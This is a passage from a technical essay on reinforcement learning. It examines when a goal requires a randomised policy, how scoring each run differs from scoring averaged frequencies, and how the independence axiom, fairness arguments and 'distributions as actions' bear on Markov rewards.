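where 1 stands for the first action and 0 for the second. After the opening 1, the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 repeats forever. If the state recorded the agent's place in the sequence, it would need only five values, and a Markov reward of 1 for each correct action would guarantee the goal.

This goal therefore needs an occupancy in the interior of K, but whether it needs chance depends on the discount factor. If γ is at least 0.5, each frequency from 0 to 1 has a fixed sequence that produces it, so the agent doesn't need chance. At γ = 0.25, the first step alone has a weight of 0.75, so no fixed sequence has a frequency between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent needs chance.

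In the fork, the agent makes its only decision at step 0, before it has any history to remember, so every deterministic policy sends all runs to the same side, whatever the discount factor. An even split requires a random choice, and even a non-Markov reward on histories cannot guarantee one, because the objective is still an expectation.

### Scoring each run separately

The scores so far apply to frequencies averaged over all possible runs. A designer could instead score the frequencies within each run and then average the scores. Scoring before averaging gives the same result if the score is linear, but it can change which policy is best if the score is nonlinear.

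The table compares the two orders for the 0.7 target at γ = 0.5, using the squared distance from the target. Every policy except the last has an expected frequency of exactly 0.7.

| Policy | Squared distance of the average | Average squared distance within runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0 | 0 |
| New draw at each step, 70% first action | 0 | 0.07 |
| One draw at the start, then repeat | 0 | 0.21 |
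| Always the first action | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When each run is scored separately, randomness lowers the score. The agent that draws once at the start has a perfect average across runs, but it scores worse than the agent that always takes the first action.

In the fork, each run spends 0.1 of its weight in the start state and 0.9 on one side, so its state entropy is 0.325. An agent that goes left with probability p has an average score of

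0.325p + 0.325(1−p) = 0.325.

When each run is scored separately, as expected utility requires, every policy ties and randomness is no longer needed. The coin toss was the unique optimum only because its score was based on the average of two kinds of run, neither of which is even on its own.

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) uses the same environment to prove that averaging before scoring and scoring before averaging can give different values under discounting. The score is a cost, the sum of the squared state frequencies, which is lower when the agent spreads its time more evenly. At γ = 0.9, the coin toss has a cost of 0.415 if the frequencies are averaged over runs first, and 0.82 if each run is scored first. The difference remains in the fork even when runs are infinitely long, because an agent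 that has taken one side can never visit the other. Earlier researchers had suggested that the difference fades in infinitely long runs.

A score for each run is a utility on histories, so the argument about lists applies to it. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves that, for runs of fixed length, there is always a deterministic history-dependent policy that maximises the average entropy within runs, although finding one is NP-hard.

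Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, convert such a problem into an ordinary decision process by treating each history as a state. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it equals the score of the finished run. The difficulty is the number of histories. With ten states and runs of twenty steps, there could be 10²⁰ complete sequences of states.

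When a score depends only on the total of each reward in a run, the agent needs to know only the current state, the totals so far and the number of steps left. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) prove this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*.

One of their examples is a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with time for three moves. It can serve three rides in A, or drive to B and serve two rides there, or serve one ride in each. These plans give ride totals for A and B of (3,0), (0,2) and (1,1). If the score is the square root of the product of the two totals, serving both neighbourhoods scores 1 and the other two plans score 0.

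Suppose the taxi tosses a coin to decide which neighbourhood to serve all day. Its expected totals are 1.5 and 1, which give a score of about 1.22 and beat the balanced plan. But on any day one neighbourhood gets no rides, so the average daily score is 0. Peng and colleagues observe that averaging the totals before scoring them makes sense for repeated decisions but doesn't measure how good a particular run will be. A resident who needs a ride today would care about the daily score.

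Neither order of scoring is more expressive in every respect. As Mutti and colleagues point out, scoring runs separately can rank individual runs but can't express some rankings of policies. In the fork, if runs are scored separately, any score that treats the two sides alike gives the coin toss and "always left" the same value.

### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave conditions under which preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some utility. Bowling and colleagues apply these conditions to preferences between probability distributions over histories. In their notation, the mixture pA + (1−p)C draws a history from A with probability p and from C otherwise. The conditions are:

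- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

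They illustrate independence with two coin flips. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first flip, because the chocolate is the same in both and shouldn't affect the choice.

Preferring the even split violates independence. Let A be a certain run to L, and B a certain run to R. By completeness, one of them is at least as good as the other. Suppose it is A. By independence, mixing each of them half and half with A preserves the ranking, so ½A + ½A is at least as good as ½B + ½A. But ½A + ½A is just A, and ½B + ½A is the coin toss, which the goal ranks strictly above A. If B is at least as good as A, the same argument works with the letters swapped.

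The other three axioms can all hold. If each p is scored by its state entropy, for example, the ranking is complete and transitive because the scores are ordinary numbers. It is also continuous because entropy changes smoothly with p, without skipping values.

These four axioms yield a utility on histories, but not necessarily a Markov reward. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Together the five axioms imply

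u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed in front of it. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. Putting the same step in front of two histories therefore multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), which can shrink the difference or remove it but can't reverse it.

In the XOR task, the agent should use each of two actions in exactly one of two states, so the better action in the second state is the one it did not take in the first. No values of γ(t) allow the preference between the actions to reverse in this way. But a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure satisfies the first four axioms, so the task breaks only the fifth, and a deterministic policy succeeds every time. The goal "always move in the same direction" also breaks only the fifth axiom if its utility is 1 for a straight run and 0 for any other.

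Constraints on averages break independence in the same way as the coin toss. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, the agent maximises one total while keeping the expected value of another at or above 0. One history has totals of 1 and −1, and another has totals of 0 and 1. An equal mixture averages 0.5 on the first total and 0 on the second, which just satisfies the constraint. The mixture is better than either history alone, because the first violates the constraint and the second scores 0 on the total being maximised.

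They also correctly claim that constraints break continuity, but their example doesn't show it, because it treats the history with totals of 0 and 1 as violating the constraint when that history satisfies it. Adding a third history from the same environment, with totals of 0 and −1, fixes the argument. The history with totals of 0 and 1 is worse than the equal mixture but better than this third history. Combining the equal mixture with any amount of the third history violates the constraint, so the result is worse than the history with totals of 0 and 1. Leaving the third history out gives the equal mixture, which is strictly better. No combination is exactly as good as the history with totals of 0 and 1, as continuity would require.

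A goal can violate the independence axiom without requiring a random policy. In another of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. It maximises the mean of its total minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the multiple is 4. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time, which scores 1. The best policy is therefore deterministic, but the agent must remember the first reward.

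Bowling and colleagues attribute this example to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. A reward can then guarantee the best policy, but the goal also violates independence. It ranks a certain total of 0 (score 0) above an equal chance of 0 and 1 (score 0.5 − 1 = −0.5). The mixture scores lower than either total does for certain. A goal requires randomness only if a mixture can score higher than both of the options it combines.

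Even a strict preference for a mixture does not make randomness necessary. For the 0.7 target, a 70/30 mixture of "always the first action" and "always the second" is better than either policy alone, so the goal violates independence. But at γ = 0.5, a fixed sequence of actions does as well as the mixture.

### Does breaking the axiom discredit the goal?

If rationality requires independence, then a goal that requires randomness is irrational, and it doesn't matter that a reward can't express it. The best-known objection to that view concerns fairness. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) criticised Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, to which Skalse and Abate compare their own result on several rewards.

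Suppose society can give a benefit to only one of two people with equal claims, and giving it to either is equally good. Diamond preferred tossing a coin to giving it directly to the first person, because the coin gives the second person a fair chance. An expected-utility maximiser would have to regard all three options as equally good. The earlier max-min goal with two people ranks the options as Diamond does.

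In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) tells a similar story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail. He loses, shows her the statement and asks for another toss.

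If the mother applied her original ranking again, she would have to agree. The same would happen after every later toss, whoever won, so she would never hand over the treat. This seems to be a serious problem for anyone who strictly prefers a mixture.

Bowling and colleagues state the principle behind Benjamin's demand as a separate axiom, sequential consistency. According to this axiom, the better way to continue after some history does not depend on what else might have happened instead. It follows from independence but is weaker, and they find it much harder to reject. The mother's preferences violate it if the earlier toss has no value in itself. Before the toss, her best plan is to give Abigail the treat if Abigail wins, but once Abigail has won, she prefers a new toss.

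Machina's mother answers that Benjamin has had his chance, and gives the treat to Abigail. She can act consistently because she evaluates the whole plan, including the risk that Benjamin has already taken. So the story shows that someone who prefers chance must take the past into account when choosing what to do next, not that this preference leads to endless tossing. In the fork, an agent that tosses a coin before moving must act on the result instead of starting its calculation again.

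Defenders of expected utility also reply that the outcomes are described incompletely. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the mother may value them differently. If outcomes of the first kind have a utility of 1 and those of the second kind 0, she maximises expected utility by tossing the coin. Tossing is no longer a mixture of the two direct gifts, so she doesn't violate independence. A second toss wouldn't improve on the first, so Benjamin has no argument for one.

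If every difference in how an outcome came about can count as a difference in the outcome, no pattern of choices can violate independence, and the axiom has no content. This reply therefore needs a reason why the difference matters. Fairness is one, since the losing child can reasonably care whether she had a chance.

Such a reason is harder to find for even coverage. A designer who wants data from both sides of the fork gains nothing from the fact that a run to L could have gone to R. The designer wants a balanced set of runs, and utility can apply to the whole set. The table does this with the cost that Santos and colleagues use, at γ = 0.9. It pools the state frequencies of several runs and then sums their squares. The middle column shows independent runs, the case Santos and colleagues consider. The last column adds an agent that remembers earlier runs and alternates between the two sides.

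| Runs pooled | Always left | Coin toss in each run | Alternate sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.618 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.456 | 0.415 |
| Limit of many runs | 0.82 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

With K runs, the expected cost of the coin toss is 0.415 + 0.405/K. The alternating agent is deterministic and reaches 0.415 after two runs. It does better than the coin toss for any even number of runs, because a coin sometimes lands on one side too often. On this reading, the designer's goal satisfies independence, and randomizing helps only if the agent can't remember its earlier runs, or if many copies of it act at once and can't coordinate.

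So the same score can represent a preference that withstands the objection or one that doesn't. The preference for a mixture is hard to dismiss if the odds matter in themselves, as they do to Diamond. But if they matter only as a way to get balanced results, the coin toss substitutes for memory or coordination.

Some people seem to want chance for its own sake, even when nobody else is affected. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries with monetary prizes. They asked some questions three times in a row and told participants about the repetition in advance. A randomly selected question determined each participant's payment, so anyone who gave different answers to the same question was in effect choosing a mixture of the two lotteries.

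About 70% of the participants changed their answer at least once within such a series, mostly on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. This alone doesn't refute expected utility, because people who are indifferent between two lotteries lose nothing by mixing them. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore also let participants pay a small fee to have a coin decide, and nearly 30% did so at least once. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money would never pay, because the coin flip can't be worth more than the better lottery, and the fee makes it worth less.

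The experiments show that some people prefer chance, but not that this preference is reasonable. Someone might pay for the coin toss to avoid the effort of deciding or the regret of choosing badly, and both could count as part of the outcome. Bowling and colleagues don't see findings about human irrationality as a threat to their account, because how people behave is distinct from the goals they express. The paid coin toss is harder to dismiss than an ordinary inconsistency, since the participants chose it deliberately and gave up money for it.

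### Making the distribution the action

The reply that outcomes should include how someone chose them has an exact counterpart in decision processes. In each state, the agent submits a probability distribution over the actions instead of picking one, and the environment draws an action from it. *Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2025) develops this idea so that a single learning method can handle discrete, continuous and mixed actions.

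They keep the original reward. If the agent submits the distribution u in state s, it receives

r̄(s,u) = Σₐ u(a) r(s,a)

on average. This is linear in u, so nothing changes about which behaviour is best, and some deterministic choice is still optimal. He and colleagues rely on this when they train the part of the system that estimates values, aiming for estimates that lead the agent towards a deterministic choice among the original actions.

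A new reward need not be linear in u. Let π̂ be any policy, stochastic or not, and define

r̃(s,u) = −Σₐ (u(a) − π̂(a|s))².

This reward is never positive, and it is 0 only if the agent submits the probabilities that π̂ uses in that state. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it submits π̂'s probabilities in every state it visits. The reward is Markov on the new actions because it depends only on the state and the submitted distribution. A reward of this form can guarantee any goal for which some memoryless policy is best, including the even split.

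The next table applies this to the fork at γ = 0.9. The middle column gives the normalised value of an ordinary reward of 1 per step in L. The last column gives the expected new reward at s0, where π̂ is the fair coin.

| What the agent submits | Probability of L | Ordinary reward in L | New reward at s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surely left" | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| "Fair coin" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Surely left" or "surely right", after tossing its own coin | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.5 |

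The last two agents visit L and R equally often, but only one receives the full new reward. The reward depends on how the agent came to go left, just as the mother's utility depends on how Abigail came to get the treat.

This is consistent with the theorem that every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy. In the new process, the optimal policy is deterministic because it always submits the same distribution in the same state. In the original process, r̃ isn't a Markov reward because it depends on the agent's action probabilities. Likewise, the entropy bonus in regularised training is a fixed reward on distributions but not on the original actions.

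Whether an agent's behaviour counts as random therefore depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Jiang (2019) makes a similar point about value functions in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Researchers can often treat the same processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the optimal value function depends on which they choose.

The main drawback, as with the log-policy reward, is that someone must know π̂ before writing the reward. In the fork, the designer can avoid this by rewarding each submitted p with its score, which also ranks all the submitted distributions correctly. This generally fails in longer problems, because rewards for separate states add up while the score depends on all the frequencies together. The XOR task remains impossible in the equality sense for the same reason. For any reward on distributions, the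 values of its two acceptable policies still have the same sum as the values of its two unacceptable ones.

Calculating the reward also requires information that the run doesn't contain. A run to L looks the same whether the agent submitted a fair coin or "surely left", so whoever assigns the reward must be able to read the agent's probabilities or do the sampling for the agent.

The set of actions also becomes much larger. With ten original actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible distributions in each state, and without rounding there are infinitely many. He and colleagues report that treating distributions as actions makes the estimated direction of improvement less noisy when the value estimates are accurate. But the value estimates become harder to learn, because they must cover every distribution the agent might submit instead of every action. To address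 this, they use each observed action to update the estimates for other distributions that could have produced it. This works for the inherited reward, which depends only on the action drawn. With r̃, the same action earns a different reward under each distribution, so the learner would also have to recalculate the reward for each distribution it updates.
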